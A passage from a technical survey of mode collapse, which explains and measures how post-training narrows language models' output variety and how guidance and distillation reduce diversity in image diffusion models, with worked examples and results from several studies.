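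The ratio can grow exponentially only while the reward advantage persists, although Sinha and colleagues describe its growth as exponential and the collapse as inevitable. In the example, the advantage shrinks towards zero as the wrong answer disappears, so the ratio keeps rising but more and more slowly. Training that stops early may therefore leave considerable variety. A KL penalty changes the objective and pulls the ratio back towards the reference model's, though only weakly if β is small. Sinha and colleagues nevertheless state that the equation holds regardless of KL penalties, provided the objective remains expected reward.

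The proposed remedy divides each answer's reward by its current probability, which cancels the advantage of being common. Training then aims to give each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. The remedy was applied to GRPO, a popular training method that scores each answer against a group of others to the same prompt. Each outcome's probability was estimated from how often it appeared in the group.

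On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good regions, ordinary GRPO put most of its probability on one of them, while the corrected version covered them all. The corrected version's distance from the ideal distribution was about a tenth of ordinary GRPO's. On a four-dimensional grid, the correction reduced the distance by only 29%. The method also needs a way to recognise when two outputs have the same outcome, which is simple for a position on a grid but harder for a story.

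### When the model can't represent the target

Dymetman studies rewards of 0 or 1 and finds that a small KL penalty weight β is harmful in practice, though not in theory. Without the penalty, any model that always answers correctly gets the maximum score, whether it uses one correct answer or all of them. With the penalty, as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. If a reference model gives three correct answers probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, the filtered model gives them 20%, 44% and 36%. The filtered model therefore keeps all the variety that the reference model had among correct answers.

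A real network can't reproduce the filtered model exactly, because it always gives some probability to wrong answers and has limited capacity to tell right answers from wrong ones. Training can therefore only approximate the filtered model, and a small β favours accuracy over variety in the approximation. Dymetman illustrates this with two candidates. The first is right 93% of the time and keeps the three correct answers in the filtered model's proportions. The second is right 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to one answer.

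The second candidate's average reward is 0.05 higher than the first's, but its KL divergence from the reference model is 1.22, compared with 0.44. It therefore scores higher overall when β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064. Training would favor the varied model at β = 0.1 and the collapsed one at β = 0.02. If concentrating on a few answers is the easiest way for a network to avoid mistakes, lowering β will push it to do so.

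This argument restores part of the explanation based on the direction of the divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues assume that large models are flexible enough to match their target, so the direction matters little. Dymetman assumes that they usually aren't, in which case reverse KL can again favour a few answers. Dymetman suggests using a divergence that rewards a model for covering the filtered model's answers, as Kruszewski and colleagues do. They therefore disagree partly about how closely real networks can fit the target, which neither derivation establishes.

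### How far training gets

Most of these results describe an optimum that real training may never reach. At β = 0.001, for example, the predicted ratio is 2.7 × 10⁴³. But training uses answers sampled from the model, so once the weaker answer's probability falls to one in a million, it rarely appears and training has almost no further chance to lower its probability. The actual ratio would probably stop far short of the predicted one, though users would notice no difference. A short training run might also end while both answers are still common.

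Developers don't always optimise the objective in the formula. Some drop the KL penalty, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that reward training then no longer exactly matches reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues mention that GRPO may have accidentally used an estimate of forward KL. The derivations also assume that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately, but a network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on mathematics could change how a model writes stories.

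Whether a model loses variety, and how much, therefore has to be measured. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that, depending on the model and dataset, outputs can be more varied than the human data they should match. It also cites evidence that some model families lose the most variety during training on example responses, before preference training, and none of these derivations covers that earlier stage.

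## Measured loss of variety in post-trained language models

Researchers measure how much variety a model has lost by giving it the same prompt many times and comparing the answers. *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023) reports that when ChatGPT was asked for a joke a thousand times, 917 of the 1,008 jokes it gave were versions of the same 25. A count like this doesn't show which stage of training reduced the variety.

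In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) looked for the stage of post-training at which Olmo 3 models lose variety. Olmo 3 is an open model family whose developers publish the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. The researchers compared 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters.

### Three ways to train the same model

The 13 versions are a base model and three lines of training that branch from it. The Think line is trained first on 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and finally with rewards for correct answers and no KL penalty. The Instruct line has the same three stages, but its first stage uses 2.2 million examples from more sources, without reasoning traces. The RL-Zero line applies reward training directly to the base model.

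The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6 on 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summaries, stories and questions about contested values. They removed any reasoning trace and compared only the final answers. The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning each stage removed or restored, averaged over the tasks:

| Line | Training on examples | Preference training | Reward training | Variety left at the end |
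|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7% | 93% |

The Instruct line starts from the Think model after its first stage, not from the base model. At that point the model had only 38% of the base model's variety, and training on the broader examples raised this to 62%. The same method therefore reduced variety with one set of data and increased it with another, which is evidence against attributing the loss to a single method.

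Karouzos and colleagues suspect that two teachers are too few. That is plausible, but the two sets of examples also differ in format and content, and the models had different starting points. A better test would vary only the number of teachers. Both model lines ended with about the same variety, so in this study the data affected when variety was lost more than how much.

The RL-Zero result shows that reward training without a KL penalty doesn't always cause collapse, although Sinha and colleagues described collapse as inevitable when training maximises expected reward. But the RL-Zero models may have stayed varied because the training changed the base model so little. They solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model.

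### How the choice of measure changes the result

Karouzos and colleagues used four measures of variety, and on some tasks they disagree. The table shows the results for stories:

| Measure | What a higher score means | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | More distinct word sequences, adjusted for length | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| SBERT | Answers further apart in meaning | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
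| NLI | Answers that contradict each other more | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| Vendi | More effectively different answers, out of 16 | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The trained models' stories were more alike than the base model's, even though their wording was more varied. Counting only word sequences would have led to the conclusion that training increased variety. The base model's low score for wording may also be due to loops within single stories, which would reduce the number of distinct sequences. GPT-4.1-mini, which the researchers used as a judge, preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's about 97% of the time, so the loss of variety came with a large gain in judged quality.

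Temperature explains little of the difference between the models. The base model's variety in meaning was only slightly higher at the model's recommended settings (temperature 1.0, top-p 0.7) than at those used in the study. However, the recommended settings also exclude more low-probability tokens, which offsets part of the effect of the higher temperature. The researchers didn't run this check on the trained models, so it doesn't show how much variety those models would regain at a higher temperature.

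### Losing wrong answers and losing valid ones

A drop in variety can be an improvement. If a model gives 16 answers to a problem and eight are wrong in eight different ways, correcting them reduces variety without losing anything useful. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured variety among correct answers only.

On GSM8K, the average distance between answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model. Among correct answers, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, so about 70% of the drop remains when wrong answers are excluded. The researchers' own estimates of this share are 57% to 64% for mathematics, 83% for a test of following precise instructions, 38% for MBPP (a set of short programming tasks) and less than 10% for HumanEval.

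The estimates for programming are the least certain. The comparison needs at least two correct answers to the same task, and the base model solved few tasks, so its correct answers come mostly from easier ones. The result also depends on the measure here too. When the researchers compared the structure of correct MBPP programs instead of their text, the average distance fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think, a substantial loss of variety among correct solutions.

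A model that loses valid answers can benefit less from majority voting, a common way to improve accuracy by sampling many answers and taking the most frequent one. Voting works only if the errors differ. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both solved about 49% at the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting over 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

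### Similar answers from different models

Open-ended requests have no answer key for separating valid responses from wrong ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 100 such requests from real users and sampled 50 responses to each from more than 70 models, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. For a single model, the average similarity between response vectors (1 means identical) exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

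Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models answered a request for a social media motto with the same words. Using several models instead of one may therefore add less variety than users expect. Min-p sampling at temperature 2.0 reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. For reference, Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between responses to unrelated requests. But any two responses to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared pairs of the original responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.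 These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8.

The original figure of 61% is still two to three times the stricter baseline, so the effect is smaller but remains. The problem also seems to persist in newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors on 12 topics, and the average similarity between responses from the same model was 0.805.

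They also used a language model to label what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses from the newer models and in 90.2% of the 2,150 original responses they examined. Jiang and colleagues had described a second, smaller group around time as a weaver, but weaving appeared in only 3.3% of those original responses. The models concentrated on one idea, with many rare alternatives. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics, so results for it exaggerate the problem.

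Neither study shows that people would give more varied answers. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, and a group of them might choose that comparison almost as often as the models did. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but discarded them because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

### Asking a model to choose at random

Random choice avoids the problem of a human baseline because the correct distribution is known. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked seven models that accept both text and images to pick at random among equivalent options. They repeated each of 200 items 50 times at temperature 1.0, with explicit reasoning suppressed. Their randomness index divides the entropy of the choices by the highest possible value, so 1 means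 a perfectly even spread and 0 means the same choice every time. The table shows four of the models:

| Model | Text, English | Text, Chinese | Images, English | Images, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| GPT 5.1 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

A model that picked the same one of four options 49 times out of 50 would score 0.07, while fair random choice would average about 0.98 over 50 tries. All seven models scored well below 0.98. But the study didn't include base models, so it can't show that post-training caused the bias. A model that is bad at random choice can still write varied stories, because a story gives it hundreds of words to vary instead of one.

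### Models that are too varied

When a model is meant to imitate a population, researchers can compare its variety with that of real people. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* does this with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question are the same. For answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

C = p₁² + p₂² + …

The collision ratio R is the model's collision probability, C, divided by the human one. If people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four survey answers, while a model gives them 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%, C is 0.30 for people and about 0.54 for the model. R is then 1.8, which means the model's answers vary too little. An R below 1 means they vary too much. R measures only spread, so a model could have an R of 1 while giving the most common human answer the lowest probability.

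The researchers tested four instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on three large opinion surveys. Three gave too narrow a range of answers on every survey, with median ratios from 1.6 to 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to the human level. The researchers also compared the structure of programs the models wrote to solve programming problems. Both Gemma models' programs varied too little and both Qwen models' varied too much, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64.

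Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1, lowering those above it and raising those below it. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, all four models had median ratios within 10% of the human level on every survey. Smaller datasets could move the ratios further from 1. Early in fine-tuning on one US survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose to 2.22 before it recovered.

The paper also proves that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If that divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. A model that closely matches the distribution of human answers must therefore have similar variety. The proof doesn't cover how much data this takes, and it holds only for the population that supplied the answers.

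These results show that post-trained models don't always produce too little variety. However, the human programs had all passed the tests for their problem, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety in code may come from incorrect programs.

### Asking for several answers at once

Changing a prompt is easier than fine-tuning, which requires access to modify the model and suitable human data. Along with their theory that raters prefer familiar text, Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, in which the prompt asks for several answers and a probability for each. A typical prompt is "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model lists one joke with a probability of 0.35 and another with 0.25, and a program then draws one joke from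 the list according to these probabilities.

In creative writing, the method increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for one answer directly, and Zhang and colleagues report no loss of factual accuracy or safety. The gain may come mainly from asking for a list rather than from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured the share of possible answers to simple questions that a model gave when asked for up to 50. Adding a request for probabilities to the list prompt changed coverage from 89% to 90% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 90% to 84% for GPT-4o. The test used only questions with definite answers, so stated probabilities may still help with stories or poems.

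Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, applied the method to character names, because models overuse names like "Elara" and "Elias" in stories. They had 20 models write stories with placeholders for the names, then asked for five sets of names with probabilities and drew one set. This reduced the chance that two characters shared a name by 89% on average. When they also penalised names that had already appeared often, the chance fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. Banning a fixed list of names worked less well, because the models then overused other names and made up more names.

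Rewording a request can also help. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet "known for startling, unexpected imagery", the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the share of unclassifiable responses rose from 20% to at least 39%. The prompt clearly spread the vectors out more, but it may not have produced many new ideas.

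### If the loss is in the weights, why does a prompt help?

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether writing a reasoning trace first makes a model's answers more alike. They began each Think model's response with an empty reasoning section, so that the model answered directly. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval. Variety in meaning barely changed on most tasks, so the reasoning format was not what made the answers similar on those tasks. They conclude that changes at the time of use can't restore variety by themselves, because the loss lies in the model's weights.

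Variety recovered in summaries of Reddit posts, although the researchers write that no task recovered. Without reasoning, the final Think model's score rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the judge preferred its summaries to the reference summaries only 13% of the time, down from 38%, so some of the regained variety was probably worse writing.

The experiment shows that one change of format doesn't restore variety on most tasks, which is narrower than the conclusion. The same weights can give a narrow distribution for one prompt and a broad one for another. In the random-choice test, for instance, Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78 on text in English and 0.18 in Chinese. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Format* that common prompting conventions may suppress variety. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that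 having a model reason in a mix of languages increases variety.

A request for a list changes what the model has to predict. Separate requests for one joke all start from the same text, so the model gives the most probable joke each time. In a list, the second joke follows the first, and lists in the training data rarely repeat an item. Verbalized sampling therefore draws on a different distribution and leaves the narrow one for single jokes unchanged. Zhang and colleagues restore variety with a prompt, which shows that the model can still produce other answers, but not that post-training left its usual behaviour unchanged.

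Prompting can't recover answers that a model no longer connects with the request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, distinguish a narrow default from a loss of steerability, the ability to take another view when asked. They trained three models to favour one side of cultural disagreements, such as individual freedom over duty to the group, and tested them throughout training. When the models were trained on example answers, their default shifted almost completely to the trained side within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. At first, the models could still argue for the other side on request, but this ability declined as training continued.

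In most of the failures, the model could no longer recognise which of two answers expressed the view it was asked to take. Training it only to recognise such answers restored much of its steerability, or ability to take a requested view, and mostly preserved its default view. These experiments pushed each model towards one side more heavily than ordinary post-training would, so they don't show how often commercial models lose steerability. They do suggest a way to test for the loss. If a model's answers stay narrow even when a prompt describes the missing alternative, the model has lost steerability as well as default variety.

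## Image diffusion models: guidance, distillation and loss of variety

Researchers knew of mode collapse in image generators long before they studied it in language models. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a design from 2014, one network generates images and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. The generator is trained to fool the discriminator, and a few convincing images may be enough for that. It gets feedback only on the images it makes, so it learns little about the kinds it leaves out. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hybrid Distillation*, describe how collapse follows when real and generated images barely overlap. The discriminator can then memorise particular real images, and the generator settles on a few outputs that the discriminator classifies as real.

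Many image diffusion models return very similar pictures for the same prompt, although researchers had reason to expect them to keep the variety of their training data. Unlike a GAN's generator, which is trained against a second network, a diffusion network has to estimate the noise in every training image, so neglecting one kind of image raises its error. Much of the loss of variety comes from guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence during sampling, and from distillation, which trains a fast model to imitate a slow one.

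### How guidance narrows the output

At each denoising step, a guided model estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it. Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in 2022, exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = estimate without prompt + γ × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

With γ = 1, the guided estimate is the ordinary estimate for the prompt, and larger values move it further from the estimate made without the prompt. If the estimates for one pixel are 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, γ = 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.95. Users accept the loss of variety because guided images match the prompt better and look sharper.

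Guidance aims at a sharpened density, proportional to

p(x|c)^γ × p(x)^(1−γ)

where p(x|c) is the probability of image x given prompt c, and p(x) is its probability without a prompt. This favours images that the prompt makes much more likely.

For example, suppose an image is a single number. Given the prompt, it follows a bell curve with centre m and a standard deviation of 1. Without the prompt, the curve has centre 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The precision of a bell curve is 1 divided by its variance, and raising the curve to a power multiplies its precision by that power. At γ = 7.5, the sharpened density has a precision of 7.5 − 6.5/4 = 5.875, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.41, and its centre moves to 7.5m/5.875, or about 1.28m. The outputs would therefore be less than half as spread out as the images that fit the prompt, and more extreme.

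Guided sampling only approximates this density. Each step combines two noisy distributions, which does not give the same result as adding noise to the sharpened density. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) gives an example with bell curves in which guided samples vary less than the sharpened density. In this example, they vary least with DDIM, a sampler that adds no randomness after the initial noise.

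For the example above, the equations of a deterministic sampler with very small steps can be solved exactly. The output is centred at about 1.44m, and its standard deviation is 1^7.5 × 2^(−6.5), or about 0.011, which is about 37 times narrower than the sharpened density. Real images are far more complicated, so these numbers don't carry over, but the example shows that the sharpened density can badly understate the loss of variety.

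Distributions with several peaks behave similarly. *Characteristic Guidance* (2023) found that deterministic guided sampling significantly reduced diversity in an experiment with a mixture of bell curves. *What does guidance do?* (2024) analyses mixtures whose parts have sharp edges. According to Pfrommer and colleagues' summary, it found that stronger guidance pushes samples to the edge of the range that fits the prompt, not towards the most common images.

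### Predicting where the outputs collapse

These results show that guidance narrows the output, but they do not show which images remain. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derived an answer for a simplified case. They assumed that the images for a prompt form several clusters, each a bell curve of the same shape and all equally far from a common centre. They also assumed that images generated without the prompt form a single broad bell curve at that centre. They chose a single curve because unprompted images are usually of much lower quality than prompted ones.

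In this case, guidance does two things. It moves each cluster γ times as far from the centre and multiplies its variance by γ, which exaggerates the features that distinguish the clusters. This enlarged mixture would be the whole answer if the sampler started from noise with variance γ. But the sampler starts from noise with variance 1, so it mostly reaches outputs that come from small starting values. The true density is the enlarged mixture multiplied by the weight

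γ^(n/2) × exp(−(γ − 1)z²/(2γ))

where n is the number of dimensions and z is the size of the starting noise that leads to that output. The weight is highest at z = 0, so outputs concentrate around the image that the sampler would make from a start of all zeros.

In one dimension, the formula shows how an existing imbalance grows. Suppose two well-separated clusters hold 60% and 40% of the images for a prompt. A starting value of zero leads to the larger cluster. The larger cluster's share rises to about 76% at γ = 7.5 and about 81% at γ = 12.

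Pfrommer and colleagues also proved that, however strong the guidance, the weight never falls off faster than a bell curve as wide as one of the original clusters, so the outputs can't shrink to a single image. But this limit doesn't guarantee each cluster a minimum share. The clusters move apart as γ rises, and in the 60/40 example the smaller share keeps falling towards zero.

The limit also depends on the overall distribution being no wider than one cluster, an assumption the researchers call unrealistic. In the earlier example, where the overall curve was twice as wide as the curve for the prompt, the standard deviation under deterministic sampling halves each time γ rises by 1, with no lower limit above zero.

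The researchers tested their predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX-Klein-9B and models they trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They generated 10,000 images for each prompt or class at each guidance strength. Stronger guidance pushed images along the directions the theory predicts but had no net effect along random ones. The distributions within clusters also became lopsided in the predicted way.

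One test of where the outputs collapse used FLUX-Klein-9B and prompts with two plausible outcomes, such as an animal facing left or right. Starting from all zeros often distorts the image badly, so the test used ordinary noise with only the coarse patterns removed. The outcome that eight of these starts agreed on served as the prediction for images generated from 512 ordinary starts. For prompts that began with a nearly even split, the predicted outcome became more common as guidance increased, but the other still appeared.

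This supports the theory, but the main plot shows only the five prompts with the largest increases, so it overstates the typical effect. The researchers also made the predictions at the strongest guidance they tested. If outputs at that setting tended towards one outcome for some other reason, the eight altered starts would probably show the same tendency.

### When one image per prompt hides the loss

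Image benchmarks often score a single image per prompt, which can't reveal a loss of variety. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k images meets the benchmark's criterion. If a model succeeds on a prompt with probability q, its pass@k on that prompt is 1 − (1 − q)^k. Suppose model A always succeeds on half the prompts and never on the rest, while model B succeeds 30% of the time on every prompt. With one image per prompt, A scores 50% and B scores 30%. With eight images, A still scores 50%, but B scores 94%.

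Guidance has a similar effect on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. On GenEval2, which tests whether images contain what the prompt asks for, a guidance strength of γ = 7 scored best with one image per prompt. With a few more images per prompt, γ = 3.5 overtook it, and eventually γ = 1 did too. Stronger guidance increased both the number of prompts on which the model succeeded reliably and the number on which all 256 images failed.

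Moderate guidance doesn't always cause this loss. For FLUX.1-dev, another open image model, γ = 3.5 stayed ahead on GenEval2 at every number of images tested. Pass@k also measures variety only indirectly, through success. Extreme guidance can distort images, so some of the failures may come from distortion rather than from reduced variety.

### Why distillation can favour a few images

A standard diffusion model may need 28 to 50 denoising steps per image. Few-step distillation trains a student model to produce similar images in one to four steps, which saves most of the computation. The student's images often look as good as the teacher's or better when a benchmark samples only one image per prompt.

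Distribution-matching distillation trains the student to match the teacher's whole output distribution. Its ideal loss is the reverse KL divergence, KL(student‖teacher), which is mode-seeking. Developers can't calculate this loss directly, so they add noise to the student's images and compare two estimates of how to make the noisy images more probable, one from the teacher and one from a helper model trained on the student's output. They use the difference between the estimates to update the student.

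Suppose a teacher model draws a couch from the left half the time and from the right half the time, and produces a flawed image once in 100,000 attempts. A student that always draws it from the left has a reverse KL divergence of 0.69. A student that draws both views equally often but produces flawed images 10% of the time has a higher divergence, 0.83, so minimising this loss selects the student with one view. Minimising the forward divergence would select the varied student, which has a value of 0.11, while the value for the one-view student is infinite.

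Adversarial distillation trains the student against a discriminator, as in GANs. Peng and colleagues show that an ideal discriminator would push the student in the same direction as the difference between the two estimates in distribution matching. Both losses can therefore favour a few dominant kinds of image.

Consistency distillation instead trains the student to predict the same final image from any point along one of the teacher's denoising paths. Each starting noise therefore has its own target, so a student that mapped every noise to the same image would make large errors. MeanFlow, a related method, trains the student to reproduce the teacher's average movement along the path.

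Wang and colleagues compared five students with their teachers on four benchmarks, using 256 images per prompt. With one image, every student outscored its teacher. With more images, the teachers overtook four of the students on all four benchmarks. The exception was LCM-SDXL, which was trained with a consistency loss. The five pairs also differed in design and training data, so the comparison can't show that the loss was the reason.

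### One teacher, one student design, three losses

Wang and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. They distilled FLUX.1-dev into the same four-step student design on the same million images, and changed only the loss. DMD2 combines distribution matching with an adversarial term, ADD uses an adversarial loss without distribution matching, and MeanFlow uses neither. At each stage of training, they generated 128 images for every GenEval2 prompt. They measured coverage as the expected best score among 64 images, and variety as the average distance between vectors representing images of the same prompt:

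| Loss | Best score among 64 images | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| DMD2 | Rose early, then fell | Fell sharply |
| ADD | Peaked early and stayed below the teacher | Fairly steady, but well below the teacher |
| MeanFlow | Rose throughout and ended above the teacher | Almost constant |

All three students in the table used a guidance setting of 3.5, so guidance can't explain why DMD2 lost variety and MeanFlow kept it. In further tests of DMD2 at settings of 1 and 7, coverage and variety fell late in training even at 1, and stronger guidance made the decline worse. At the end of training, DMD2 at a setting of 7 fell behind the teacher once each prompt had eight images, and trailed by more than 11 points at 64. At a setting of 1, it stayed ahead of the teacher, though its lead narrowed.

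Both the loss and guidance therefore contribute. But no student used distribution matching without an adversarial term, so the experiment can't show how much each part of DMD2 contributed. FLUX.1-dev also takes the guidance setting as an input and learned to imitate guided images, so a setting of 1 may not fully remove guidance's influence.

Researchers disagree about what causes mode collapse in distilled models. Peng and colleagues attribute it to the adversarial loss at low noise levels, and describe distribution matching as a way to preserve diversity. They also warn that guidance can compound, because a student that has learned from a guided teacher already produces guided images. On ImageNet, they found that guidance during distillation eventually reduced diversity, so they turned it off.

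Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *1.x-Distill*, attribute the loss of variety in distilled models to strong teacher guidance at high noise levels, where the layout of an image takes shape. They turned off the teacher's guidance for only the noisiest 6% of the time range, because turning it off for more than about 8% harmed image quality. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the average visual distance between images of the same prompt was 0.659 for the teacher, 0.630 for an earlier distribution-matching student and 0.643 for their student. Their student closed almost half of the gap, but they also changed other parts of the training, so the guidance change may not account for all of the improvement.

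### A layout fixed in the first step

If distilled models lose variety at high noise levels, the first of their few steps should matter most. *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota and Bau, 2025) examined this by calculating, after each step, what the final image would be if the model kept its current noise estimate. Distilled versions of Stable Diffusion XL had largely fixed the layout after one step, while the original model needed about 30% of its steps to reach the same point.

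They then let the original model perform the first of four steps and the student the other three. They measured variety as the average perceptual distance between 100 images of the same prompt, averaged over five prompts. They also report FID, which compares statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and it reflects both quality and variety:

| Version | Variety | FID | Seconds per image |
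|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 50 steps | 0.337 | 12.74 | 9.22 |
| Student, 4 steps | 0.264 | 15.52 | 0.64 |
| Original for the first step, then student | 0.350 | 10.79 | 0.64 |

The combined version was more varied than the original on three of the five prompts. Guidance may be one reason, since the combination produced the most variety when the original model used almost no guidance in the first step. Simply skipping the student's first step also increased variety and gave an even lower FID of 10.12, but the images matched their prompts less well.

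In *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the replacement on a four-step student of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Using the teacher's path for the first step raised diversity from 0.214 to 0.312, with gains on 98 of 100 prompts. Replacing only this step gave 91% of the gain available from replacing more steps. The unchanged later steps could therefore still turn different layouts into different images.

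The result was also higher than the teacher's diversity of 0.269. The measure is the average distance between images, whether or not the differences are desirable, so some of the extra diversity may come from flaws.

Calling on the teacher for every image costs time and memory. Tang and colleagues therefore developed ReSeed, which adds a small set of trained constants to the student's network during the first step only. They trained these constants on about 8,000 pairs of prompts and starting noises, so that the student's first step would end where the teacher's path did. ReSeed increases the number of parameters by less than 0.005% and leaves the rest of the student unchanged:

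| Model | Teacher's diversity | Student's diversity | With ReSeed | Student's FID | With ReSeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.269 | 0.214 | 0.294 | 37.4 | 33.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.283 | 0.236 | 0.328 | 32.5 | 29.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.242 | 0.158 | 0.234 | 40.2 | 34.7 |

Diversity rose by 37–48%, but some quality scores fell. On the two Stable Diffusion models, two scores that predict human preferences fell by 0.7–2.8%, and the images matched their prompts slightly less well. On FLUX.1-dev, prompt matching improved a little, but the preference scores fell. In a video model, diversity rose by 27%, but the videos contained less motion and followed the prompts less closely.

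The added constants are the same for every prompt and every starting noise, so they must increase variety by changing how the student responds to differences in the noise. Distillation had therefore left much of the student's ability to make varied images intact. Guidance still limits the repair, because the student learns from a guided teacher. When Tang and colleagues raised the teacher's guidance from 1 to 10, the repaired student's diversity fell from 0.313 to 0.287.

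### Comparison with language models

Guidance is a sampling setting, like temperature in a language model, and a user can weaken either without retraining. If every image were equally likely without the prompt, the sharpened density would be p(x|c)^γ, the same change that a temperature of 1/γ makes to token probabilities. Distillation can build this sharpening into the model's weights. The student models that Tang and colleagues repaired had learned from guided teachers but ran without guidance themselves, so users had no guidance setting to lower.

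The sharpened density also has the same form as the optimum of reward training with a KL penalty. The reference model is the prompt-conditioned model p(x|c), the reward is ln(p(x|c)/p(x)), and the penalty weight β is 1/(γ − 1), or about 0.15 at γ = 7.5. Reward training changes the weights to approach its optimum, but a guided sampler can end up far from the sharpened density, as the bell-curve example showed.

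Reverse KL is also used in both fields, but with different targets. In reward training, the target itself can be narrow. An unguided image teacher is a varied target, so a student collapses only if it fails to match the teacher. The FLUX.1-dev experiment therefore fits Dymetman's argument that the direction of the divergence matters when a model can't represent its target, and it doesn't contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, who assume the model can.

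Other parallels between image diffusion models and language models are mostly in terminology. "Distillation" of a reasoning model usually means training on the teacher's written traces by maximum likelihood, which penalises the student for giving low probability to anything in those traces. The Olmo 3 Think model lost most of its variety in this kind of training, so a loss function that favours a few dominant outputs can't be the cause.

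The first denoising step also resembles the opening words of a text, since both constrain what follows. But the first step sets the layout of the whole image at once, while a language model can still change direction many tokens later. Lee and colleagues prevented repetition within one text by replacing the first two tokens of a loop. That result doesn't show that changing a text's opening words would restore variety across many texts, as changing the first step did for images.

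## Diffusion language models: repetition when many words are filled in at once

Most large diffusion language models use masked diffusion, in which a special mask token stands for a blank. During training, developers replace a random share of a text's tokens with masks, and the network learns to predict the missing tokens from those on both sides. To write a response, the sampler starts with a row of masks. At each step, the network computes probabilities for every blank, and the sampler fills in some of the blanks, usually those where the network is most confident. The chosen tokens normally stay fixed, and the network runs again on the partly filled text.

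A sampler that fills four blanks at a time writes 64 tokens in 16 steps, whereas an autoregressive model needs 64. But this speed can lead to repeated words. In *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse*, Hong, Yoon and Hwang (2026) show a caption that the model LLaDA-V wrote at this rate, which begins "A prominent clock clock tower".

### Choosing each word separately

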